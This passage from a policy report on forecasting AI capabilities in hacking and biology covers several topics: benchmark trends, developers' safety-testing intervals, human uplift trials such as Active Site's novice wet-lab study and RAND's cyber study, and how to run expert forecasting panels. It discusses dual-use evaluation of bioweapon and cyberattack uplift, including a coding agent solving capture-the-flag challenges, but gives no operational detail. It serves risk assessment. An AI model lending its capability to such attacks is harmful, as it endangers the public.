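Anthropic, however, used only 35 of the 40 problems, and its set-up was probably better than most of those behind the forecast. TakeOverBench, which lists lower scores, has Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% in September 2025, so the forecast for the simple set-up was only about four months late. Pimpale and colleagues noticed at the time that their two Cybench predictions were close together, probably because few people had yet tried hard to get good results on the test. The "best available" data behind the other forecast therefore understated what models could already do. They also warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too conservative.

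The most systematic check since then is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight kinds of curve to past data and scored each on how well it predicted results up to six months later. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Nobody could have drawn the second line in September 2024, so the finding is partly hindsight. Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning would have reached 150 points in about June 2027, but GPT-5 reached that score in August 2025. Using a different dataset, Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been only slightly too low over the following year, so the size of the error depends heavily on the data used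 to fit the trend.

The newer line has been tested only briefly on models outside its data. The last record in that data is Claude Fable 5's 162.5 points in June 2026. By 1 September the line had risen to about 165, but no model in the data of that date had beaten Claude Fable 5. The record was therefore about two months behind the line, well within the normal gap between record-breaking releases. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September.

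### Why abilities seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On many tests, scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. If dangerous abilities develop this way, measurements of today's models give no warning of them.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. For example, a sum might have a five-digit answer that counts only if every digit is correct. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the full answer about 3% of the time, while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will succeed 59% of the time. The underlying skill may improve steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long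 time and then rises sharply. Giving credit for each correct digit would show the improvement earlier.

Ruan and colleagues support this view. When they included enough models, several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict from models weaker than a small version of Meta's Llama 2. However, their evidence predates reasoning models, and a smooth curve only helps forecasters who can tell where it starts to rise. While every model scores close to zero, they can barely distinguish an easy test that models are about to pass from a hard one that models won't pass for years.

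For misuse, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because an attacker who completes half of an intrusion may get nothing. If an attack has *n* steps and a model completes each with probability *r*, without any chance to recover from a mistake, then:

chance of completing the attack = rⁿ

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, takes 32 steps. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete it about 3% of the time. With 97% success per step, it would complete it 38% of the time, and with 99%, 72% of the time. Forecasters therefore need very precise measurements of the per-step success rate.

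In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. If every step were equally hard, as this simple model assumes, those averages would imply success rates of about 95.3% and 97.6% per step, and completion rates of 21% and 46%. Opus 4.6 never finished, and Mythos Preview finished three times in ten. This suggests that the later steps were harder, although with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance. Under the simple model, halving Opus 4.6's failure rate per step would more than double its predicted completion rate.

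Real attackers can often retry a failed step. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, one independent second try raises that to 99%, and its chance of finishing the whole attack rises from 3% to 72%. The retry only helps if the model notices the failure and the failure hasn't ruined the attack. Better error-checking or a larger token budget can therefore substantially increase what a model can do, even when its score on single steps has barely changed.

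A new training method can also change the trend, as reasoning did. Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly their index would reveal a doubling in the rate of progress. Under moderate noise, it took two to three months. But in simulations where progress had not accelerated, the method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. A government could order more tests in response to such an alarm, but the alarm is too unreliable to justify an expensive countermeasure by itself. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's approach, describes a similar check, which divides the recent rate of progress by the earlier one. Anthropic applies it to about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so the company may well see a change before outsiders do.

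### Whether one index is enough for hacking and biology

Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and that its hacking ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is generally true, a forecast of general ability should also predict hacking ability well. Scores in different subjects tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared how 15 tests ranked the same models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories.

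Part of this agreement arises only because newer models are better at almost everything. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that release date explained about half the variation in the main factor behind a set of test scores. With linear methods, several factors predicted scores on a test left out of the analysis better than a single index did, but with methods based on decision trees, the single index did better. Using several factors to predict hacking ability is therefore worthwhile only if they forecast later models' scores better than the single index does.

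The general index contains almost no hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* had to add 34 of them to build a separate cyber index. An earlier version, from June 2026, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The general index shows no comparable jump that spring. GPT-5.5 Pro, which held the record in April, was less than two points above the trend, or under two months of progress. Mythos Preview has no published general score, so it may have been unusually good at everything. Still, a forecaster who watched only the general index would have had no sign that hacking ability was about to jump so far ahead of its trend.

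Hacking also involves several skills. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting known flaws, but Epoch AI found it much less clear that the model was better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search for flaws. In curl, which had already been heavily checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Most tests in the cyber index measure attacks on known flaws, so the index is a poor guide to when models will find more unknown ones.

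The relationship between general ability and performance in one domain also varies by developer. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their general ability predicted, and worse on a test with images. To estimate the earliest date at which any model reaches a hacking threshold, a government should therefore add the usual lead of the developer strongest in code to the score predicted from general ability.

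Performance on written biology tests probably follows the general index, because these tests require the same knowledge and reasoning as many tests in other subjects. Practical help in a laboratory may not follow it. Epoch AI found evidence of acceleration mainly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and found none on a fourth measure, an unusual set of machine-learning tasks. If progress in practical biology has not sped up either, a forecast based on 14 points a year will give dates that are too early.

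Specialised biological models could cause the opposite error. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences and can't take most of the tests in a general index. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used one called Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. Forecasters could not have predicted this from scores in mathematics or coding. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field. Forecasters need to track these models separately, by whether their designs work, and to test what a general model can do with one of them as a tool.

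### Safety margins between tests

Developers can't run every dangerous-capability test on every version of a model. Their early safety policies instead set a maximum amount of progress between tests, measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upwards for better methods. The relationship between compute and capability that Ho and colleagues estimated makes it possible to convert these intervals into time:

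months of average progress = 12 × 0.168 × ln(multiple of effective compute) / 0.55

| Policy | Test again when effective compute has grown | Average progress in that interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | 2.5 months |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 5.1 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 6.6 months |

The conversion is rough, as the sixfold interval corresponds to between 4.7 and 7.8 months depending on the family of models used to estimate *k*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a three-month limit to catch improvements made after the main training. Anthropic extended its limit to six months in its 2024 policy.

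Anthropic's first policy also included a buffer. Its warning tests were supposed to be easy enough that a model would fail them only if it needed at least six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that only just failed would be tested again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, when it should still need 1.5 times as much to reach that level. The sixfold increase would take 6.6 months and the fourfold increase 5.1, leaving a margin of about a month and a half.

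The margin works as long as the dangerous skill grows in step with effective compute. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend. Even three months, the low end of Epoch AI's range, is twice the spare margin. A model that narrowly failed the warning tests could therefore have exceeded the dangerous level before its next test.

The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview show how much hacking ability can change during one model's development. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, about three months ahead of the trend, and the April version had gained roughly another four months' worth of progress. A developer that tested the early checkpoint and released the April version would have used up nearly all of a fourfold interval without starting a new model.

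A safer rule would base the margin on the largest jump so far in the domain itself, and shorten the testing interval until the buffer covers both normal progress and another jump of that size. For hacking, a seven-month jump would use up the entire sixfold buffer, so the warning tests would also have to trigger earlier. This would cause more false alarms, because easier warning tests will flag models that are still well short of the dangerous level.

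### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

A test score, however well predicted, is still only a proxy for uplift, and human trials are too slow to repeat for every new model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using past trials to estimate the uplift from a new model. They define uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

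They would then fit a regression, which estimates how much each benchmark score contributes to the uplift:

U ≈ β₁ × benchmark₁ + β₂ × benchmark₂ + … + βₙ × benchmarkₙ

A new model's benchmark scores would give a quick estimate of its uplift. Researchers would run another human trial only as a spot check, or when the estimate passed a level set in advance. Cyber and biology would have separate equations, because different skills matter in each. The proposal would save a lot of time if it worked, but nobody has yet fitted the equations to enough data to know whether it does.

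Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks. The data are public for only one. Only five report ratios, nine in total, and seven of those come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The tasks range from answering research questions to planning an attack, and several reports omit the number of participants.

The results are also too noisy to separate one model from another, so even the right equation would be hard to fit to them. In two of Anthropic's trials, people used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The ratio was 2.1 in the first trial and 1.5 in the second. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 in the second trial. Sonnet 3.7's two scores therefore differed by 0.6, three times the 0.2 difference between the two models in the second trial.

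Using a ratio also causes two problems. First, if nobody in the group without AI succeeds, *U* is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a completely new capability, which is sensible as a warning, but a regression can't use an infinite number. Second, when the task has a maximum score, the ratio also has a maximum. If people without AI already score 50%, no model can more than double their score. Predicting the two groups' scores separately would avoid both problems.

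Benchmark scores have mostly risen together, so a small dataset can't show which of them drives uplift. Two equations could fit the old trials equally well but give different predictions for a new model that is unusually strong in one subject, which is the case a government most needs to get right. Identifying which scores matter would take repeated trials of the same task, with similar participants and published data, across several generations of models from different developers. Until then, a government can use benchmark scores to decide which model to put through a human trial next, but should not substitute them for the trial.

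## From test scores to what people can do with a model

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That summer, Active Site, a research non-profit, gave o3 and similar models to people with almost no laboratory experience. These novices completed a set of virus-making tasks slightly less often than people who had only the internet. An official could have concluded from the test score alone that the danger had arrived, or from the trial alone that it was years away, because the two measured different parts of the work and neither covered all of it.

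### From knowledge to harm

A person who wants to misuse biology has to know what to make and roughly how. They must then turn this knowledge into a protocol, written steps that suit their equipment, and carry it out by hand. They also need materials and a way to use what they have made. A written test measures the knowledge and some of the planning.

If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all of them is the product of the separate chances:

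chance of success = knowledge × protocol × laboratory skill × materials × use

Suppose a person has a 50% chance (an invented figure) of getting through each of the five stages. Their chance of getting through all five is about 3%, and a model that made the first two stages certain would raise it to 12.5%. If the chance of obtaining materials were 1% instead, the same model would raise the total from about 0.06% to 0.25%. The uplift is fourfold in both cases, but in the second nearly every attempt still fails, so a forecaster needs the success rates as well as the ratio between them.

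Critics of written tests often object that the bottleneck is materials and equipment. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced an early test of hazardous knowledge, gives three replies. Automation and outsourcing may make laboratory work easier to arrange, some kinds of knowledge help people get around shortages of materials and equipment, and knowledge of a worse pathogen raises the expected damage even if few attempts succeed. These are good reasons to keep testing knowledge, but a test score still doesn't tell us the probability of harm.

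### The dispute over hands-on skill

The other common objection concerns tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down or teach. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Ouagrham-Gormley that identified tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. If that is still true, a model could contain all the knowledge in the virology literature and still be of little use to a beginner.

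How much a model can help depends on the kind of know-how. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) suggested that AI would hardly affect muscle memory, such as handling a pipette. But AI could supply the small adjustments that experienced researchers make without recording them, and combine knowledge normally held by specialists in different fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models can already provide some tacit knowledge and can help troubleshoot over video and audio.

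Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, think people exaggerate the whole barrier. In October 2026 Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimated how long different skills take to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and keeping samples sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
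| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which thousands of students learn every year. The times are the scientists' own estimates, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The main question is whether someone could finish a dangerous project without a failure that takes expert judgement to diagnose. Such a failure is more likely in a longer project.

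Lead time depends on whether manual skill is the main obstacle. If it is, better models will change little until they control laboratory equipment. But if beginners can learn the manual work in a few weeks, they are mostly held back by planning and diagnosis, and models are getting better at both.

### What models know and what people can write with them

The Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the 94% figure, covers laboratory methods and problems with experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts scored 21.1% and a model called Beam scored 52%, tying for third among 13 models. On a similar test about human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with 31% for experts.

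The five best models on the second test scored within one percentage point of each other, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Both tests also give the model a problem that an expert has already noticed and described in technical language. A beginner whose cultured cells are dying may not know that anything is wrong, or may ask a vague question and be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one.

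AISI has found a similar lead in general biology. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that a model first beat biology PhD holders on AISI's private question set in 2024. AISI adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

AISI therefore also tested whether people could plan better with a model. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using a model were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus than people with only the internet. AISI checked feasibility in a real laboratory, so this is better evidence than a score for how plausible a protocol sounds.

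CSIS gives the figure as 4.7 times the odds, which can be a much smaller effect than 4.7 times the probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 2% of people could write a workable protocol without a model, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 9% could with one, or more than four times as many people. If 40% could already do it, the share would rise to 76%, less than twice as many. "Nearly five times likelier" is accurate only if success without a model is rare.

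A larger study, which tested attack planning, found less uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared access to a pre-release frontier model with access to the internet, using 527 red teams of non-experts who played the attacker in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. It confirmed material uplift only in the radiological scenarios. This is consistent with AISI's result, because planning an attack is a different task from writing one laboratory protocol, and a study that requires uplift to pass a set threshold can miss smaller gains. But AISI's figure can't be applied to biological planning in general.

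AISI also reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. (In a wet lab, people handle real biological samples.) To estimate how much the model helped, a forecaster needs to know how often similar people succeed without one.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site made that comparison in a randomised trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI models.

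The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to produce but not how, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA into rings called plasmids, and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. Together, these tasks model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors judged the samples without knowing which group had made them.

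| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference in percentage points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

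The first row shows the main outcome, which Active Site had registered before the trial began. The result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters who had tried to predict it.

The cell-growing results are the best evidence that the models helped. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without. That difference was statistically significant, but the main analysis of this task fell just short of significance. Hong and colleagues also analysed four individual tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the tasks were independent, chance would produce at least one result this strong about a fifth of the time.

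Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The group with AI models was ahead on 21 steps and behind only on the final step of DNA assembly. These results are not independent, since someone who starts a task early is likely to be ahead at several later steps too, so they are weaker evidence than the count suggests. In a statistical model that allowed for this, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

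The results give some support to each side of the dispute over hands-on skill. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth, which supports SecureBio's view of basic techniques, but only five of those 76 people finished all the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what sterile technique looks like.

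### What the trial could have missed

Four of 77 people completed the core tasks with models, and five of 76 without. The difference is:

4/77 − 5/76 = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points

The standard error measures how much this difference would vary by chance if Active Site repeated the trial with new people:

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the result is −1.4 points, give or take 7.5. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to rare events and got a range of −9.9 to 6.9 points. At the top of that range, models would have roughly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.5%. Two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead.

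The trial was too small because so few people finished. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Hong and colleagues later calculated how likely the trial was to detect smaller effects, given the success rate they actually saw without models:

| True rate without models | True rate with models | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (planned) | 40.4% | 90% |
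| 6.6% | 17.4% (three times the odds) | 73% |
| 6.6% | 12.3% (twice the odds) | 36% |

Even if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have failed to detect the effect nearly two times in three. So models could have had an effect that would matter a great deal to a government, and the result could still have been "no significant uplift".

The trial is more informative about large effects. With four successes in 77, the true success rate was probably below 13%. If a forecasting question requires at least one novice in five to succeed with a model, we can therefore be fairly confident that the answer is no for the models of mid-2025.

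Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. It is still the best single estimate of the average effect, and it suggests a modest benefit.

None of these ranges accounts for the differences between the trial and a real attempt. The trial was easier in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly, and did not require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because participants had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study in the evenings, limits that a real attacker would not face.

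Participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for troubleshooting, though that count excludes images sent to Claude. Heavier users did not do significantly better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

### Bad advice and clumsy hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tested whether the trial shows that beginners know what to do but can't do it. For their paper *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, they went through the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

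They began with DNA assembly, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 before doing any physical work. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. The trial had recorded 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly, although many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Only 12 succeeded, so the records made it look as if the other 44 had failed during the physical work.

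Of the 60 people who requested materials, 12 succeeded and 48 failed. Of those who failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked. That leaves 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12, or 41%, succeeded. If all 60 had been given a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes, about twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the lab.

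Much of the bad planning came from the models, which often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. In DNA assembly, for example, the group with models did slightly worse than the group without.

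Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. Choosing DNA pieces is a computing problem, so models can get better at it without any improvement in people's lab skills. These improvements make a larger effect in the next trial more likely, but they don't show how large it would be, because participants still have to ask the model, understand its answer and follow it.

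### How RAND's null result expired

A null result on whether AI helps people hack is already out of date. RAND gave novices and more technical users up to eight hours to work on capture-the-flag challenges, and gave some of them frontier chatbots from August 2025 to help. The chatbots produced no statistically significant uplift, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges even with AI.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models as of April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and humans gave only minor help, such as dealing with stalled programs.

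The original study may have been sound, but it measured what people could do with a chatbot. A chatbot suggests a command and leaves the user to run it, understand the error message and decide what to ask next, and a novice can fail at any of those steps. An agent runs the command, reads the error and tries again. It takes over stages in the chain from knowledge to harm that previously depended on the user, so the user's lack of skill matters much less.

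RAND's retest changed both the model and how people used it, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Coding agents already existed in 2025, and spies used one of them, Claude Code, in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November. The null result may therefore never have applied to people using agents. A trial of chatbots alone would have made this capability look further off than it was.

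The retest also had no novice participants. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could get the same results, which is plausible given the simple prompts, but the retest didn't measure how often novices succeed. One model's run took less time and money because it built on progress another model had already made on a target. And no one was defending the systems, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would perform against a guarded network.

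Biology probably won't change as abruptly, because a person or a machine still has to handle the cells. AI is starting to take over part of this work for some tasks. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments. Researchers still designed the experiments and did the bench work, so this is far from a machine that could replace a novice's manual work.

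Agents are also still weak at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and compared their choices with the laboratory's. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed. A user who can supply the right hint will therefore get more from the same agent than a novice will, which is a reason to expect skilled teams to benefit first.

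Published tests may also overstate how well agents handle routine laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that existing tests use images and charts selected for scientific papers, whereas real work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations. OpenAI therefore built 100 tasks from raw experimental data. Rising scores on such tests would be an early sign that Active Site's result is going out of date, although only a trial with people could confirm it.

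### Using a trial in a lead-time estimate

A forecaster should date a trial by the release of the models it tested. Active Site's sessions ended in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026. Someone who cites those results in December 2026 as evidence about current AI is describing models well over a year old. The same problem is common in medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication.

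Repeating trials with the same design is the best way to measure how fast uplift is growing. METR recommends running them about every six months, and notes that four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. That trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but METR expects later ones to be quicker, and adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. Active Site plans to repeat its trial. The next one should include agents and tools as well as chatbots, and keep an internet-only group so the results are comparable.

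The number of participants should depend on the smallest effect that would change a government's plans. For a 90% chance of detecting a true difference, with the same kind of one-sided test that Active Site planned, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *p₁* is the success rate without a model and *p₂* is the rate with one. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, detecting a rise of 15 percentage points takes about 90 people in each group, slightly more than Active Site had. Detecting a doubling of the success rate takes about 350 in each group.

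When a trial that large is impossible, measuring each step gives more information from the same people. It can also show which obstacles are likely to be overcome first, as the re-examination of DNA assembly did. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), based on a small pilot, goes further and argues that uplift studies should aim for rich description and give up on statistical power. That is good advice for finding out why people fail, but a lead-time estimate also needs a success rate.

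Between trials, researchers can put participants' questions from earlier trials to new models and count how many serious errors remain. This takes days and would show whether a known cause of failure had disappeared. It can't replace a new trial, because a better answer would have led the participant to ask something different.

Finally, the forecast should start from the whole range of results that the trial allows. Suppose the target is for 20% of novices to complete the core tasks with a model, and the odds of success double every year. Nobody has measured that rate, so it is only an illustration. The lead time is then:

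years to target = log₂(target odds / current odds)

| Success rate with models in mid-2025 | Years to reach 20% | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% (bottom of the 95% range) | 3.6 | Early 2029 |
| 5.2% (measured) | 2.2 | Autumn 2027 |
| 12.6% (top of the 95% range) | 0.8 | Spring 2026 |

The dates are almost three years apart even though the growth rate is the same in every row. If the true rate in mid-2025 was 12.6%, novices reached the target months ago, and no one has yet run the trial that would show it. A government that bases its forecast only on the measured 5.2% would plan for autumn 2027 without knowing that, on the same evidence, novices may already have reached the target.

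## Asking experts and forecasters

Trials take months and trends can change, so a government will also want to ask people what they expect, which it can do in a few weeks. Specialists and forecasters have already made many predictions about what AI will be able to do in hacking and biology by specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to show which errors people tend to make.

### How to run a panel

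A panel needs specialists, who know what happens in a laboratory or a network, and generalists with a good forecasting record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counts people as superforecasters if they finished in the top 2% for accuracy in any year of a US intelligence research tournament, or did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. Superforecasters mostly earned the title on geopolitical questions, so their skill may not fully carry over to AI.

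Each person should write down a forecast before hearing anyone else's. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this in 2022 with 169 people. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first submitted their own forecasts, then discussed them online, with experts and superforecasters in separate groups, and could revise their answers. Keeping the first answers lets an official see how much the discussion changed people's forecasts, and ask whether new information or a confident speaker changed them.

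Asking forecasters for quantiles is better than asking for a single date. A forecaster gives the dates by which the event has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. Suppose someone answers mid-2027, 2031 and "after 2045". By this forecast, a government that needs two years to put a countermeasure in place already has at least a 10% chance of being late, even though the median date is 2031. Forecasters also need to be able to answer "never", or their later dates will be too early.

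Conditional questions connect something measurable to the harm that matters, as in "If a trial in 2027 finds that 25% of novices succeed with a model, how likely is a major outbreak in 2028?" They need careful wording when the condition is a policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains that such a forecast can confuse an event's effect with its causes. A forecaster might reasonably give a higher risk of an outbreak if Britain makes DNA screening compulsory next year than if it doesn't, because a frightening incident would be a likely reason for passing the law. Question writers should therefore specify that the government acts without any new incident.

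After the first round, the organiser circulates the participants' reasons along with their numbers and asks for new estimates. Participants can then spot mistakes they couldn't see from the numbers alone, such as relying on last year's test score.

The last step is to combine the answers, usually by taking the median. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the 2022 tournament, has scored the 38 of its 172 questions that have come due. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones. They still did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. An official should therefore compare the panel's median with a trend extrapolation and ask the panel to explain any gap.

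The median also hides disagreement. If five people put the chance of a capability appearing by the end of 2027 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is 21%. The official should see all five numbers and find out what the person who said 60% knows.

### Two studies, two opposite errors

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies on AI and biology in which forecasters made opposite mistakes. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the first, which included a question about the Virology Capabilities Test. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the second, which asked people to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial before they were known.

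| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, 22 superforecasters | 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists |
| What they predicted | When a model would beat the best of five teams of virologists on the test | The share of novices with models who would complete all three core tasks |
| Forecast | After 2030, for most people | 27% at the median |
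| Result | OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025 | 5.2% |

The first group expected the capability to arrive more than five years later than it did. The second group expected about five times as many novices to succeed as did.

### Scoring the trial forecast

Quantile loss is a standard way to score this kind of forecast. It charges the forecaster for each point of error, with a weight that depends on the quantile *q*:

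loss = q × (result − forecast), if the result is above the forecast

loss = (1 − q) × (forecast − result), if the result is below it

A lower loss is better. Suppose a forecaster gave 30% as the 90th percentile, meaning they saw only a 10% chance that the trial's success rate would be higher. The actual result of 5.2% would give that forecaster a loss of about 2.5 points, while a result of 55% would have given a loss of 22.5. The rule therefore penalizes forecasters who claim more certainty than they have.

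At the median, *q* is 0.5 and the loss is half the absolute error. For the full sample, that is:

0.5 × (27 − 5.2) ≈ 11 points

| Group | Forecast without models | Loss | Forecast with models | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 0.7 | 16% | 5.4 |
| Virologists | 30% | 11.7 | 40% | 17.4 |
| Full sample | 12% | 2.7 | 27% | 10.9 |
| *Trial result* | *6.6%* | | *5.2%* | |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. A forecast that used the superforecasters' 8% for novices without models, and assumed that models would not help, would have been off by only 1.4 percentage points for the group with models.

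The superforecasters had the lowest loss, but this is weak evidence that generalists forecast such trials better. Parry and colleagues compared them with all the experts together. If superforecasters and experts did not really differ in accuracy, gaps at least this large would appear by chance about 24% of the time for the group with models and 73% for the group without. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups of forecasters kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples, well short of the usual 95% standard.

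The ranking of individuals favours the generalists somewhat more. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions, and the top 15 included ten of the 30 superforecasters, five of the 30 biosecurity experts and none of the 17 virologists. But all 12 questions were about the same trial, which had unexpectedly low success rates, so anyone who habitually gives low numbers would have done well.

Superforecasters also gave low probabilities in the 2022 tournament, which made them less accurate than the experts on four questions about AI progress. On average, they gave a probability of 9.7% to what happened, while the experts gave 24.6%. Across all the tournament questions resolved so far, the two groups were about equally accurate. A government should therefore hear from both, without assuming that superforecasters are more reliable about AI or that virologists are more reliable about what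 novices can do.

### Why the errors went in opposite directions

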